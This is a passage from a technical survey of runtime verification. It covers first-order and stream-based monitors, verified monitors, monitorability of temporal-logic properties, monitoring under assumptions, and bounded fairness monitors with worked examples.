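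The tool names the subformula that causes a rejection, but the actual problem can still be hard to work out, according to the comparison in *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025), although its own simple specifications caused no trouble. The restriction comes from the finite tables rather than from the logic. In *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) represented infinite answers by automata and allowed unrestricted negation, but this approach is orders of magnitude slower. For ordinary database queries, *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) describes translating a query into two safe ones. If the second has an answer, the original query's answer is infinite. Otherwise, the first gives the right result.

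DejaVu, another first-order monitor, avoids the restriction on negation by storing sets of values as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no choices. It supports only past-time formulas, and its basic version has no time windows. It can compare values only for equality, so it cannot check whether an amount exceeds a limit.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) shows that no single MFOTL formula can express, for networks of every size, that a record can reach a forbidden host through some chain of open channels. For a network of known maximum size, a longer formula can list the possible chains. MFOTL can express patterns with one shared deadline, but only awkwardly. For example, to describe a login after three wrong passwords, all within 600 seconds, MFOTL needs a separate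 window for each of the three gaps, and there are 180,901 ways to divide 600 whole seconds among them. Regular expressions with a single time limit avoid this problem, and some newer monitors support them.

### What memory depends on

A monitor is *trace-length independent* if its memory does not grow with the number of events it has processed. Basin and colleagues add a stricter requirement for fast streams. A monitor is *event-rate independent* if its memory also does not grow with the *event rate*, which they define as the number of time-points with the same timestamp. A monitor that is only trace-length independent may handle a few thousand events a day but run out of memory on a day with millions, when its verdicts may matter most.

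The past-time recurrence meets both requirements, because a burst of a million events only overwrites the same bits a million times. Future operators are harder. For example, the formula a U[0,1] b requires a b within one time unit and an a at every time-point before it. If the trace has an a at time 1, two a's at time 2 and a b at time 3, the formula is false at time 1, because the b comes two units later, and true at both time-points with timestamp 2. The monitor can't give any of these verdicts until the event at time 3 arrives. The usual design keeps undecided time-points in a queue, and with a million a's at time 2 the queue would have over a million entries.

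No monitor can avoid this growth if it must output its verdicts in order. Basin and colleagues therefore let the monitor also output an *equivalence verdict*, a statement that two time-points will have the same verdict, before either verdict is known. In the example, the second a at time 2 must get the same verdict as the first, so the monitor outputs that equivalence and keeps only the first in memory. It identifies a time-point by storing a timestamp and a position among the events with that timestamp. The position takes 20 bits for a million events with the same timestamp, so memory grows with the logarithm of the event rate, which is why the method is only "almost" event-rate independent. The earliest undecided time-point always gets an ordinary verdict eventually, so a user who only wants the first violation can ignore the equivalences.

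This guarantee does not extend to rules about data. For the payment rule, the approval table grows with the number of accounts that received an approval in the last 24 hours. Without this time window, the monitor would have to store every approved account forever. In the worst case, MonPoly's memory use grows polynomially with the size of the trace so far. In a study with Google, MonPoly's developers handled a log of more than 26 billion events, covering two years and 0.4 terabytes, by dividing it into slices and running the monitor on each slice separately.

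### Stream languages

Another family of monitors replaces logical formulas with equations. A *stream* is a sequence of values, and a specification defines output streams in terms of input streams. Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Stream runtime verification of real-time event-streams with the Striver Language*, illustrate the idea with Lola, the first language of this kind. In slightly simplified notation, two of its equations are:

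- always_p := p and always_p[−1, true]
- count_p := count_p[−1, 0] + (1 if p, otherwise 0)

The expression always_p[−1, true] is the value of the stream always_p one step earlier, or "true" at the first step. The first equation is the past-time recurrence for "p has always held". The second has the same structure but uses addition instead of "and", so it outputs a count rather than a verdict. Similar equations can compute averages, distances and other statistics.

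An equation can also fail to define a unique stream. For example, no stream satisfies a := not a, while every stream satisfies a := a. RTLola, a successor of Lola for real-time systems, detects such cases before monitoring starts. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains the check. RTLola draws a graph of which streams refer to which others, labels each reference with its offset in time, and rejects the specification if the offsets around any cycle add up to zero. The definition of count_p passes because it refers to itself one step back. The graph also shows how many past values of each stream the monitor must keep, so for a fixed set of streams engineers can check in advance whether the monitor will fit on a drone's onboard computer.

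RTLola can evaluate a stream at fixed intervals as well as when an input arrives, which is useful when a system stops sending events. A first-order monitor that advances only when events arrive can't report a missed deadline until the next event. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Schneider, Basin and colleagues, gives an example in which every A event needs a matching B event one or two time units later. One of the A events at time 1 has no match, but the monitor reports this only when the next event arrives, at time 5. If no more events had arrived, the monitor would never have reported it. RTLola can start a timer at the A event and check for the match when the timer runs out. A regular "tick" event in the input would let a first-order monitor do the same.

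First-order logic is more convenient than RTLola for rules about many objects. RTLola handles these with *parameterised* streams, which create a separate copy of a stream for each object. In the tutorial, a drone's monitor creates a copy for each nearby aircraft and deletes it when position updates stop. The specification has to define when copies begin and end, which is easy to get wrong. For the payment rule, one might create a copy when an account receives an approval and delete it 24 hours later. But RTLola does not create a second copy for an account that already has one, so a renewed approval would not restart the 24 hours. The specification would have to track later approvals separately, whereas the first-order formula once[0,24h] approve(x) already covers them. The number of copies has no fixed limit, so the memory bound applies to each copy and not to the whole monitor.

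Stream languages differ in when an output can occur. In Striver, each stream has one expression for the times at which it may produce an event and another for the value. Gorostiaga and Sánchez's earlier paper *Striver* gives the example of a shop's stock stream, which can produce a value whenever a sale or a delivery occurs. The value is the previous stock plus deliveries minus sales. Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues' paper *TeSSLa* describes a language designed for components that share a clock but report at different speeds. TeSSLa specifications combine ready-made operators on streams instead of referring explicitly to earlier times. Both languages can produce outputs at arbitrary moments, while RTLola produces them only at input events or fixed intervals. According to Gorostiaga and Sánchez, RTLola is fast on dense input, but its memory use can grow with the trace unless there is a limit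 on how fast events arrive. They consider TeSSLa and Striver better suited to sparse input with occasional bursts.

The newest measurements for RTLola come from Baumeister, Correnson and colleagues (2025), in *An Intermediate Program Representation for Optimizing Stream-Based Languages*. They translate RTLola's equations into a simple step-by-step program, merge its repeated loops and conditions, and then either interpret it or compile it to Rust. On a group-fairness specification, the optimised interpreter ran about twice as fast as RTLola's existing interpreter. The compiled monitor ran about twelve times as fast as the existing interpreter with the optimisations, and between five and six times as fast without them. The optimisations help most with parameterised streams. They made little difference to the compiled monitor for a specification that keeps a drone inside a permitted area, because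 the Rust compiler already makes most of the same improvements.

### How monitors are checked

The algorithms behind these tools are complicated enough to contain errors, so Schneider and colleagues built VeriMon, a monitor for a large part of MFOTL, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They proved that the violations it outputs are the ones the logic's definition requires, then used Isabelle to generate an executable program from the verified algorithm. The definitions and proofs took about 3,000 lines, which they call a modest effort. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2026) contains the proof. The proof does not cover the code they reused from MonPoly to read formulas and logs.

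The first version of VeriMon provided this assurance but was slower than MonPoly, with simpler data structures and fewer optimisations. On a formula with past and future operators, VeriMon processed roughly 4,000 events per second and MonPoly 23,000. In the extended report *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues then verified an optimised monitor for a richer logic that includes regular expressions.

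A slower verified monitor can also serve as a reference for testing faster ones. In *differential testing*, several tools receive the same inputs, and any difference between their outputs indicates an error in at least one of them. Schneider and colleagues ran the verified monitor VeriMon and two unverified ones, MonPoly and DejaVu, on randomly generated inputs. They found corner cases in which each unverified tool departed from the standard meaning of the logic. This method can miss an error that all the tools share, but VeriMon's correctness proof makes a shared error in the core algorithm unlikely.

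A correct monitor can still check the wrong formula. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (2022) addresses this problem for stream specifications. Engineers write down their assumptions about the inputs and their expectations of the outputs, and an automatic solver checks that the expectations follow. On specifications from aviation, these checks exposed safety-critical errors, from wrong default values for missing past data to complex mistakes in the algorithms.

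Replaying recorded traces also tests the path from the system to the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own monitor for the timing rules of a simulated medical-evacuation agent, then exported 18 traces, with 32 time-points in total, to an unmodified copy of MonPoly. Both monitors reported violations at the same six time-points. DejaVu reported only five of them, because the sixth was a missed deadline and the version they used did not support time windows. Their whole framework took about 5 microseconds per event on average, excluding MonPoly. In a larger replay, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found the same 347 violations with four monitors, including VeriMon.

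The exercise with DejaVu also exposed a mistake in how Kekatos and colleagues had placed events in the exported log. They warn of a related error that produces no error message. A single action by the agent can make several facts true at once, and these facts belong at the same time-point. If the export places them one after another, every time window stretches by the number of extra steps, and even a correct monitoring algorithm gives the wrong verdict.

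## What a finite trace can settle

The LTL₃ monitor outputs the correct verdict after every prefix, but for GF reply the correct verdict is always "inconclusive", so the monitor is useless. Engineers want to recognise such properties before building a monitor. Researchers have proposed several criteria, but these give different results for some fairly ordinary requirements.

### Ugly prefixes and monitorability

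Good and bad prefixes settle whether a property holds. Bauer and colleagues defined a third kind, the *ugly* prefix, which no finite continuation can turn into a good or bad one. After an ugly prefix, a monitor can only output "inconclusive", however long it runs.

An inconclusive prefix is not always ugly. Amjad and colleagues give the example of p U q after several steps where only p holds. If q holds at the next step, the prefix becomes good, and if neither p nor q holds, it becomes bad.

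A property is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefix, meaning every prefix has some finite continuation that leads to a verdict. This matches Pnueli and Zaks's 2006 definition. The table applies this definition to four formulas.

| Formula | Good prefixes | Bad prefixes | Type | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | none | any with a step that lacks p | safety | yes |
| F q | any with a q | none | co-safety | yes |
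| GF p | none | none | neither | no |
| ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p | any with an r, and p or q at every step before it | any with a step that lacks p and q, and no r up to then | neither | yes |

No finite prefix is good for G p, because p can still fail later, and none is bad for F q, because q can still hold later.

The last formula is undecided as long as every step has had p or q and none has had r. If r comes next, the until part is true and the prefix is good. If the next step has none of the three, both parts fail and the prefix is bad. So no prefix is ugly. The formula is still not a safety property, because a trace with q alone at every step violates it but has no bad prefix, since r could always come later. Nor is it a co-safety property, because a trace with p alone at every step satisfies it, but p could fail after any prefix, so no prefix is good.

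Any finite prefix can be continued so that p holds at every later step, which satisfies GF p, or so that p never holds again, which violates it. No finite prefix is therefore good or bad for GF p. Since this also applies to every finite extension of a prefix, all prefixes are ugly, including the empty one, and a monitor for GF p can never reach a verdict.

The same reasoning applies to FG p and to G(request → F reply). *On monitoring linear temporal properties* (Havelund and Peled, 2023) says that such properties have *zero monitoring information*. The properties with zero monitoring information are exactly the liveness properties whose negations are also liveness properties. To monitor recurrence, engineers have to change the requirement or the logic, for example by using bounded fairness conditions or robust LTL.

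Some properties have ugly prefixes even though a monitor can reach a verdict on some traces. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* gives the example a ∧ X(GF b), which requires an a at the first step and infinitely many b's after it. A first step without a is a bad prefix, but every prefix that starts with a is ugly. Havelund and Peled call such properties *weakly monitorable* and suggest running the monitor until it reaches an ugly prefix, then switching it off.

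### How far monitorability extends

Every safety property is monitorable. If all continuations of a given prefix satisfy the property, the prefix is already good. Otherwise some continuation violates the property, and by the definition of safety this violating trace has a bad prefix, which the monitor would reach after finitely many steps. The argument for co-safety properties is the same, with satisfaction swapped for violation and good prefixes for bad ones.

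Combining monitorable properties with "and", "or" or "not" gives another monitorable property. Any prefix can be extended until the first property has a verdict, then extended further until the second has one. Verdicts never change, so both are then known, and together they determine the verdict on the combination. The last formula in the table joins a co-safety property and a safety property with "or", so it is monitorable.

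Some monitorable properties are not combinations of this kind. An example from Havelund and Peled requires every request to get a reply and forbids requests at two consecutive steps. Two consecutive requests after any prefix would violate the property, so no prefix is ugly. But if the service stops replying and requests never come at consecutive steps, the monitor never reports anything.

### What a monitor should guarantee

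This last example counts as monitorable only because the definition is so weak. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, uses a system with three events (failure, success and recovery) to show how much the definitions differ. The requirement is that failure never occurs and success eventually does, written (G ¬failure) ∧ (F success).

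This property is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, because a failure would turn any undecided prefix into a bad one. But a trace of endless recoveries also violates the property, though it has no bad prefix, and a trace with one success followed by endless recoveries satisfies it without having a good prefix. The definitions of Schneider and of Viswanathan and Kim admit only safety properties, so they exclude this one, as does an earlier definition by Aceto and colleagues.

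Under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, a verdict always remains possible, so it is never pointless to keep the monitor running. The stricter definitions guarantee that the monitor will report every violation. Aceto and colleagues order these guarantees in a hierarchy, in which weaker guarantees admit more properties. They allow traces to be finite as well as infinite, because a real system may stall. Each example in the table meets the guarantee in its own row but not the one in the next row.

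| Guarantee | What the monitor must do | Properties that qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | never give a wrong verdict | all | GF p |
| Informative | also reach a verdict on at least one trace | those with some prefix that is not ugly | a ∧ X(GF b) |
| Persistently informative | have a verdict within reach after every prefix | those with no ugly prefix | no failure and eventual success |
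| Partially complete | report every violation, or report every satisfaction | safety and co-safety properties | G ¬crash |
| Complete | report every violation and every satisfaction | only those true of all traces or of none | "true" |

A monitor that never gives a verdict is sound for every property, so soundness alone is of little use. Completeness is a much stronger requirement. If the run may end at any moment, even before the first event, a complete monitor must give a verdict on the empty trace and can't revise it later. The requirement is weaker on infinite traces, where X p has a complete monitor because two steps always decide it. Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability relative to a given prefix. Their definition corresponds to the informative level if it must hold for some prefix, and to the persistently informative level if it must hold for every prefix.

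Aceto and colleagues argue that the choice of definition should depend on what the monitor is for. A monitor that checks untrusted input to a critical component has to catch every violation, but a weaker guarantee is enough for a best-effort search for bugs. Researchers still use both kinds of definition. Bollig requires a verdict to remain possible after every observation, while *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) bases its definition on completeness.

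Diekert and colleagues point out another weakness of the more permissive definition. Any property becomes monitorable if one adds a new event to the alphabet and forbids it. For example, "replies recur forever, and the event *reserved* never occurs" is monitorable, because *reserved* would violate it after any prefix. The monitor can only detect an event that the system never produces, and it checks nothing about replies. An engineer relying on a monitor for a "monitorable" property therefore also needs to know which verdicts it can give, and on which traces.

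### Which verdict remains possible

Havelund and Peled classify properties by whether all, some or none of the violating traces have a bad prefix, and whether all, some or none of the satisfying traces have a good one. This gives nine classes, none of them empty. "No failure and eventual success" belongs to the class in which a monitor can detect some of the violations and none of the satisfactions.

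Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, start from a programmer's problem. Monitoring tools let programmers attach a *handler* to each verdict, a piece of code that runs when the monitor reports it. If a verdict can never occur, writing its handler is wasted work. Chen and colleagues divide the prefixes that are neither good, bad nor ugly into three kinds:

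- *positive*, if the prefix can still become good but not bad
- *negative*, if it can still become bad but not good
- *neutral*, if it can still become either

Every prefix belongs to exactly one of these six kinds. A property then gets one of four results, and each of the four formulas in the first table illustrates a different one. A monitor can report only violation for G p, only satisfaction for F q, and either for ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. GF p is not monitorable.

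The extra information can expose mistakes in a specification. Suppose a software component registers for notifications (r), receives them (n) and later unregisters (u). The programmer means to write r → (¬u U n), which says that if the component registers at the first step, it does not unregister before its first notification. The programmer mistakenly puts a G in front. Both formulas are monitorable, so the two-valued test does not distinguish them. The four-valued test reveals the error because a monitor can confirm the intended formula but never the one with G, which a later registration could still violate.

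Chen and colleagues apply the same analysis to the individual states of a monitor. In their example, GF r ∨ (¬n → X ¬b), b stands for a broadcast. The monitor reports satisfaction if the first step has an n or the second step has no b. Otherwise the formula holds only if GF r does, so the monitor can never reach a verdict. A tool that keeps a separate monitor for each component-event pair can then delete this one and free its memory. Their program Monic computes the four-valued result for LTL formulas and quickly gave correct answers on a standard set of 97 patterns.

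Verdicts can also be numbers. Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, ask which values a monitor can rule out after a finite observation. Suppose the monitor must output the largest value in a trace, or infinity if there is no largest. On the trace 1, 2, 3, …, it eventually rules out each finite number, but it can never confirm infinity, because after any prefix the values might stop growing. If there are only finitely many possible verdicts, a monitor that eventually rules out each wrong one can confirm the right one.

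### How hard it is to decide monitorability

The LTL₃ construction provides a simple test for ugly prefixes. A property has one exactly if its monitor has a reachable state that outputs "inconclusive" and has no path to a verdict. The property is monitorable exactly if there is no such state. However, the monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which raises the question of whether a test can avoid building it.

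An algorithm can decide whether a property given as a Büchi automaton is monitorable, meaning that every finite trace can be extended to one that settles whether the property holds. Diekert and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Their test examines each set of states that the automaton could be in after some prefix. From each set, it searches for a reachable set from which the automaton accepts either every trace or none. There may be exponentially many sets, but the test needs to store only a few at a time.

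The problem is also PSPACE-hard, by reduction from the known PSPACE-hard problem of deciding whether a nondeterministic finite automaton accepts every finite word. The reduction adds a new event b that marks the end of a word. If the automaton accepts the word before the first b, the trace is correct whatever follows. If it rejects the word, the trace is correct if and only if b occurs infinitely often. By the argument for GF p, a rejected word followed by b is an ugly prefix. The new property is therefore monitorable if and only if the automaton accepts every word.

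An LTL formula can be exponentially shorter than its automaton, so the same test needs exponential memory when it starts from a formula, which puts the problem in the class EXPSPACE. In 2010, *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* announced a proof that PSPACE is enough for formulas too, but five years later Diekert and colleagues described the question as wide open, with PSPACE-hardness as the only lower bound. They proved that a related problem, deciding whether a formula expresses a liveness property, is EXPSPACE-complete, although some of the literature had placed it in PSPACE. Their proof did not carry over to monitorability.

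Havelund and Peled state that deciding monitorability from a formula is also EXPSPACE-complete, and derive the lower bound from the result on liveness. The derivation wrongly assumes that if some trace satisfies φ and F φ is monitorable, then φ has a good prefix. The formula φ = GF p ∨ G ¬p is a counterexample. On any trace, p either recurs forever or stops at some point, so F φ is true of every trace and trivially monitorable. But φ has no good prefix, because after any prefix p could hold once more and then never again. The upper bound does not depend on this assumption. Bollig's 2026 lecture notes still give PSPACE-hardness and an EXPSPACE upper bound, so the exact complexity appears to be open.

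This matters less in practice because, as Havelund and Peled note, the test runs before monitoring starts and specifications are often short.

### Monitoring under assumptions

All these results suppose that any event can follow any other. Engineers often know more than this from a model of the system (as in predictive monitoring), facts about its environment, or another monitor. An *assumption* expresses such knowledge as a set of allowed traces, which includes every trace the system can produce. Henzinger and Saraç, in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, call a property monitorable under an assumption if every finite prefix of an allowed trace can be extended to another such prefix whose allowed continuations either all satisfy the property or all violate it. Assumptions can also help a monitor infer states it cannot observe.

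An assumption can make a non-monitorable property monitorable. Henzinger and Saraç's example is G(request → F reply), which has only ugly prefixes if every trace is possible. Suppose the service permanently stops replying if a second request arrives while an earlier one is unanswered. On the trace request, reply, request, idle, request, the verdict without this assumption is inconclusive after every event. With the assumption, the verdict becomes "violated" at the fifth event, because the last two requests will never get a reply. Two more requests in a row would lead to a violation from any undecided prefix, so the property is monitorable under this assumption.

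The monitor still does not catch every violation. If a client sends one request and never gets a reply, the verdict remains inconclusive because the assumption allows a late reply to a single request. If the service sometimes recovers after a second request, the assumption is wrong, and the monitor may report a violation on a trace that satisfies the property.

An assumption can also make a monitorable property non-monitorable. One of Henzinger and Saraç's examples, adapted to the service, requires that the service never crashes and eventually stays idle forever, written G ¬crash ∧ FG idle. Without assumptions, the property is monitorable because any prefix can be followed by a crash, which violates it. Now suppose the engineer has proved that the service cannot crash. After any prefix, the service may stay idle forever, which satisfies the property, or keep receiving requests forever, which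 violates it. No finite continuation settles which will happen, so every allowed prefix is ugly.

The engineer has lost nothing, since the monitor could only ever have given a verdict about a crash that cannot happen. The proof removes an event that never occurs, whereas Diekert and colleagues, in their objection, made a property monitorable by adding one. Safety and co-safety properties do not have this problem, since Henzinger and Saraç show that a property that is safe or co-safe under one assumption remains so under every stronger one. This is a good reason to prefer the stricter definitions when we may learn more about the system.

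Assumptions can also save memory. Suppose the events are the numbers 0 to *k*, and the property requires that, at every moment, 0 has occurred no more often than 1, 1 no more often than 2, and so on. A monitor for it needs *k* counters, one for each comparison. If another monitor already guarantees *l* of the comparisons, *k* − *l* counters are enough.

Henzinger and Saraç also give general recipes that produce, for any property, an assumption under which it is monitorable. One recipe excludes every violating trace that has no bad prefix. For GF p, that is every violating trace, so the assumption is that GF p is true. Another excludes every satisfying trace that has no good prefix, which for GF p means assuming that it is false. A third, applied to GF p, leaves no traces at all. A useful assumption about recurrence has to come from knowledge of the particular system. For instance, if a service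 that has been silent for ten steps is known never to reply again, ten silent steps refute GF reply.

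## Monitoring fairness conditions on recurring events

Engineers usually need a fairness condition, not just "replies recur forever". For example, suppose the service with two clients, A and B, can answer one of them at each step. B's reply is *enabled* at a step if B has a request pending, and *taken* if the service answers B at that step. The same terms apply to any action a scheduler can choose.

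### Weak and strong fairness

*Weak fairness* is the formula FG enabled → GF taken. If B has a request pending at every step from some point on, the service must answer B infinitely often. *Strong fairness* is GF enabled → GF taken. The service must answer B infinitely often if B's requests keep coming back, even with gaps between them. Strong fairness implies weak fairness, because a reply that is enabled at every step from some point on is also enabled infinitely often.

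Weak fairness does not imply strong fairness. Suppose B withdraws each request after one step and sends a new one a step later, and the service always answers A while B is waiting. The trace alternates forever between "enabled" and "not enabled", and B never gets a reply. The trace satisfies weak fairness, because B never waits continuously from any point on, but it violates strong fairness.

Designers use fairness conditions to prove properties of a program without knowing how its scheduler works. In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger (1998) give the example of two processes, one that keeps switching a variable x between true and false and one that keeps increasing a counter. If the scheduler runs only the second process, x never changes. Under any fair scheduler, x is true infinitely often, so one proof covers all fair schedulers.

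Model checkers also need fairness assumptions. Van Glabbeek, Luttik and Spronck (2025) report in *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms* that their model checker kept returning runs in which one thread never got its turn because another repeated a waiting loop forever. A fairness assumption excludes such runs. They warn, however, that even weak fairness is a strong assumption that may also exclude runs that really happen, and they use a weaker one. Fairness conditions are therefore worth checking at runtime when a proof depends on them.

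But no finite trace refutes either condition. As with GF p, every prefix is ugly, because after any prefix B could get an answer at every step or wait forever without one.

### A bound that nobody knows

The usual fairness conditions are also weaker than most users would want. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2008), in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games*, point out that an elevator meets the requirement to arrive "eventually" even if its response time grows without limit from one call to the next. Alur and Henzinger's *finitary fairness* excludes this by requiring that for each trace there is some number k, which need not be known, such that no wait lasts longer than k steps.

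For two processes, A and B, a schedule is *k-bounded* if it never runs the same process more than k times in a row, and *bounded* if it is k-bounded for some k. The schedule A, B, A, A, B, A, A, A, B, …, with one more A in each round, is fair but not bounded.

Alur and Henzinger justify the stronger condition by showing that every fair scheduler with finitely many states is bounded, provided it makes no random choices. Suppose a scheduler with k states runs A for k + 1 steps in a row. It must be in the same state twice during that time, so it could repeat the steps in between forever and never run B. A scheduler that is always fair has no such loop, so it runs A at most k times in a row. This bound is too large to be useful in practice, because a learned scheduler with a megabyte of memory could have 2 to the power of eight million states.

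The stronger assumption, finitary fairness, also makes more properties provable. For example, processes that run at unrelated speeds can be sure of agreeing on a common value however many of them fail, whereas under ordinary fairness they cannot be sure of agreeing if even one may fail.

For any fixed k, k-boundedness is a safety property, because a violation is certain once B has waited k + 1 steps in a row. The property that some bound k exists is not a safety property, because no finite prefix can refute it. Even if B has waited a million steps, k may be a million and one, and the service may answer B promptly from then on. No prefix can confirm the property either, because the waits could start growing without limit at any time.

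LTL cannot even express that a schedule is bounded. If a Büchi automaton accepted exactly the bounded schedules, another would accept exactly the fair but unbounded ones. Any Büchi automaton that accepts a trace also accepts one that ends in a repeating loop, so the second automaton would accept a fair, unbounded schedule that ends in a loop. No such schedule exists, because a fair schedule that ends in a loop has a longest wait and is therefore bounded.

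A monitor can still output the longest wait so far. If the longest wait is 57 steps, then k, if it exists, is at least 57.

### The counter monitor

As with a deadline for replies, an engineer has to choose k before a monitor can detect a violation. The bounded version of weak fairness forbids B's reply from being enabled for more than k consecutive steps without being taken. Let *ok* stand for "taken or not enabled". For k = 3, the formula is

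G(ok ∨ X ok ∨ XX ok ∨ XXX ok).

The monitor for this formula is a counter with five states, 0 to 3 and "violated". It starts at 0 and changes as follows:

- If the service answers B, the counter returns to 0.
- If B has a request pending and gets no answer, the counter goes up by one, and from 3 it moves to "violated".
- If B has no request pending, the counter returns to 0.

For strong fairness, only the last rule changes. If B has no request pending, the counter keeps its value, so earlier waiting still counts. Alur and Henzinger set the limit for strong fairness one step lower, but the counters here use the same limit for weak and strong fairness.

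In the table, w marks a step where B waits without an answer, s marks a step where the service answers B, and – marks a step where B has no pending request.

| Trace | Weak counter | Strong counter |
|---|---|---|
| w, w, s, w, w, w, s | 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| w, w, w, w, s | 1, 2, 3, violated, violated | 1, 2, 3, violated, violated |
| w, –, w, –, w, –, w | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, violated |

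The first trace stays within the bound. In the second, the answer comes one step too late and does not undo the violation. The third is the start of the trace that separates weak from strong fairness, and only the strong-fairness counter detects it. An engineer would probably restart the counter after each alarm to catch the next long wait. The monitor needs one small counter per client.

### What the choice of k costs

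An alarm from this monitor always means that B has waited more than k steps, but it can be a false alarm about starvation, since the service may still answer B later. A smaller k produces more of these false alarms. A larger k delays detection, because the monitor ignores every wait of up to k steps and raises an alarm only after k + 1, even if the service has stopped answering B altogether.

Random schedulers make false alarms unavoidable. Alur and Henzinger note that a scheduler that picks one of two processes by a fair coin flip at each step is fair with probability 1 but bounded with probability 0. It will eventually pass over B any number of times in a row, so the counter will raise a false alarm whatever k is. Learned policies that sample their actions can cause the same problem.

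If B always has a request pending, the average time until the first false alarm is 2^(k+2) − 2 steps, which is 30 steps for k = 3. At a thousand decisions per second, the average is about 70 minutes for k = 20 and about 139 years for k = 40. If this scheduler broke and stopped answering B, the monitor with k = 40 would still report it after 41 milliseconds. Each step added to k delays detection by only one millisecond and halves the chance that a wait exceeds the limit while the scheduler is working. Long waits are more common under bursts of heavy load, so an engineer has to measure them before choosing k.

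*Adversarial Scheduling in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2008) calls worst-case bounds far too restrictive for probabilistic schedulers. It instead requires that, after any history, every participant has a positive probability of eventually getting a turn. This definition is reasonable, but a monitor cannot check it from one trace because it depends on the probabilities of continuations that may never occur.

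### Dekker's algorithm

In Dekker's algorithm, a bound can fail even if every request eventually succeeds. The algorithm lets two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. A process that wants the resource raises a flag. If the other process's flag is also up, a shared variable called *turn* determines which process gives way. That process lowers its flag, waits for its turn, and raises the flag again. When a process finishes with the resource, it gives the turn to the other process and lowers its flag.

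The algorithm is starvation-free if reads and writes of the shared variables behave as if they happened one at a time. But van Glabbeek, Gorla and Spronck, in *On the Notions of Bounded Bypass*, describe a run with no limit on how often one process overtakes the other:

1. Both processes raise their flags, and it is process 0's turn.
2. Process 1 lowers its flag to give way, then pauses for a long time.
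3. Process 0 uses the resource and leaves. It can then return as often as it likes, because process 1's flag is down.

When process 1 resumes, it reads that it has the turn, raises its flag and gets the resource after at most a short wait. The algorithm is therefore fair, but it is not boundedly fair because a pause can be arbitrarily long. If pauses had a fixed maximum length, the two processes together would have finitely many states, and the loop argument above would give a bound on overtaking.

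The result also depends on which event counts as the request. If it is the last time process 1 raises its flag, Dekker's algorithm does satisfy a bound. Van Glabbeek and colleagues reject this reading because any starvation-free algorithm could then achieve a bound of zero by adding one more "request" just before entry. They start counting when a process completes the first instruction of its attempt. Anyone who writes a counter monitor also has to choose the request event, and choosing a late one leaves part of the wait uncounted.

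A fairness monitor can miss a total stall, depending on what it counts. One textbook definition of fairness limits how many times a process may lose a competition for a resource. An algorithm that makes every process wait forever satisfies this definition, because no process ever wins and so none loses. Likewise, a monitor that counts only how often other processes overtake a waiting one would raise no alarm if the whole service froze. Counting steps or clock time avoids this problem, provided the steps or clock ticks continue when the service stops.

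### Grading violations with robust LTL

Another approach keeps the formula but grades the verdict. In LTL, a trace on which p fails once violates "always p" just as much as a trace on which p never holds. *Robust LTL* distinguishes four grades of "always p": p holds always, eventually always, infinitely often, or at least once. A trace's value has one bit for each grade, and each grade implies the next, so the values range from 1111 if p always holds down to 0000 if it never does.

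Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, build monitors for this logic. After each event, the monitor gives each bit its own LTL₃ verdict, written 1, 0 or ?. They use the example of a drone that should always be in stable flight, written s. Only four outputs are possible for "always s":

| Steps seen so far | Always (G s) | Eventually always (FG s) | Infinitely often (GF s) | At least once (F s) |
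|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| only stable ones | ? | ? | ? | 1 |
| only unstable ones | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
| both kinds | 0 | ? | ? | 1 |

If wind makes the take-off unstable, the output is 0???, and it becomes 0??1 once the drone is stable. An ordinary LTL₃ monitor would output "violated" at the first unstable step and never change that verdict.

Mascle and colleagues repeated an experiment by Bauer and colleagues on 97 formulas drawn from a survey of common specification patterns. All 97 are monitorable in robust LTL, but 43 (44%) are not monitorable in LTL. For 76 of the formulas, the robust monitor also has more distinct outputs than the LTL monitor. The robust monitors are small, with at most eight states. For formulas that are monitorable in both logics, they are on average about 1.5 times as large as the LTL monitors.

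The improvement from 56% to 100% is less impressive than it looks because the two figures use different tests of monitorability. An LTL formula is monitorable if a final verdict always remains possible. A robust LTL formula is monitorable if, after every prefix, at least one of the four bits is decided or could still be decided. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) notes that the monitor determines only a certain degree of satisfaction or violation. It also incorrectly states that all properties become monitorable in robust LTL. Mascle and colleagues give counterexamples, including the negation of GF s and a formula that is monitorable in LTL but not in robust LTL.

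The output 0??1 means only that the drone has been stable at least once and unstable at least once. A drone that wobbled for one second and then flew steadily for an hour gets the same output as one that was steady for one second and has been tumbling ever since. The two middle bits, which concern recurrence, stay undecided for "always s" after every prefix, so once the output is 0??1, it never changes and can't show a later loss of stability. Two ordinary LTL₃ monitors, one for G s and one for F s, would provide the same information.

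The result is worse for fairness conditions. For GF s, the first three bits all mean "infinitely often" and the fourth means "at least once". If s means that the service answers B, the output changes from ???? to ???1 at the first B and never changes again, so the monitor can't distinguish a service that answers B only once from one that answers B every second. Strong fairness, GF enabled → GF taken, gives the same two outputs.

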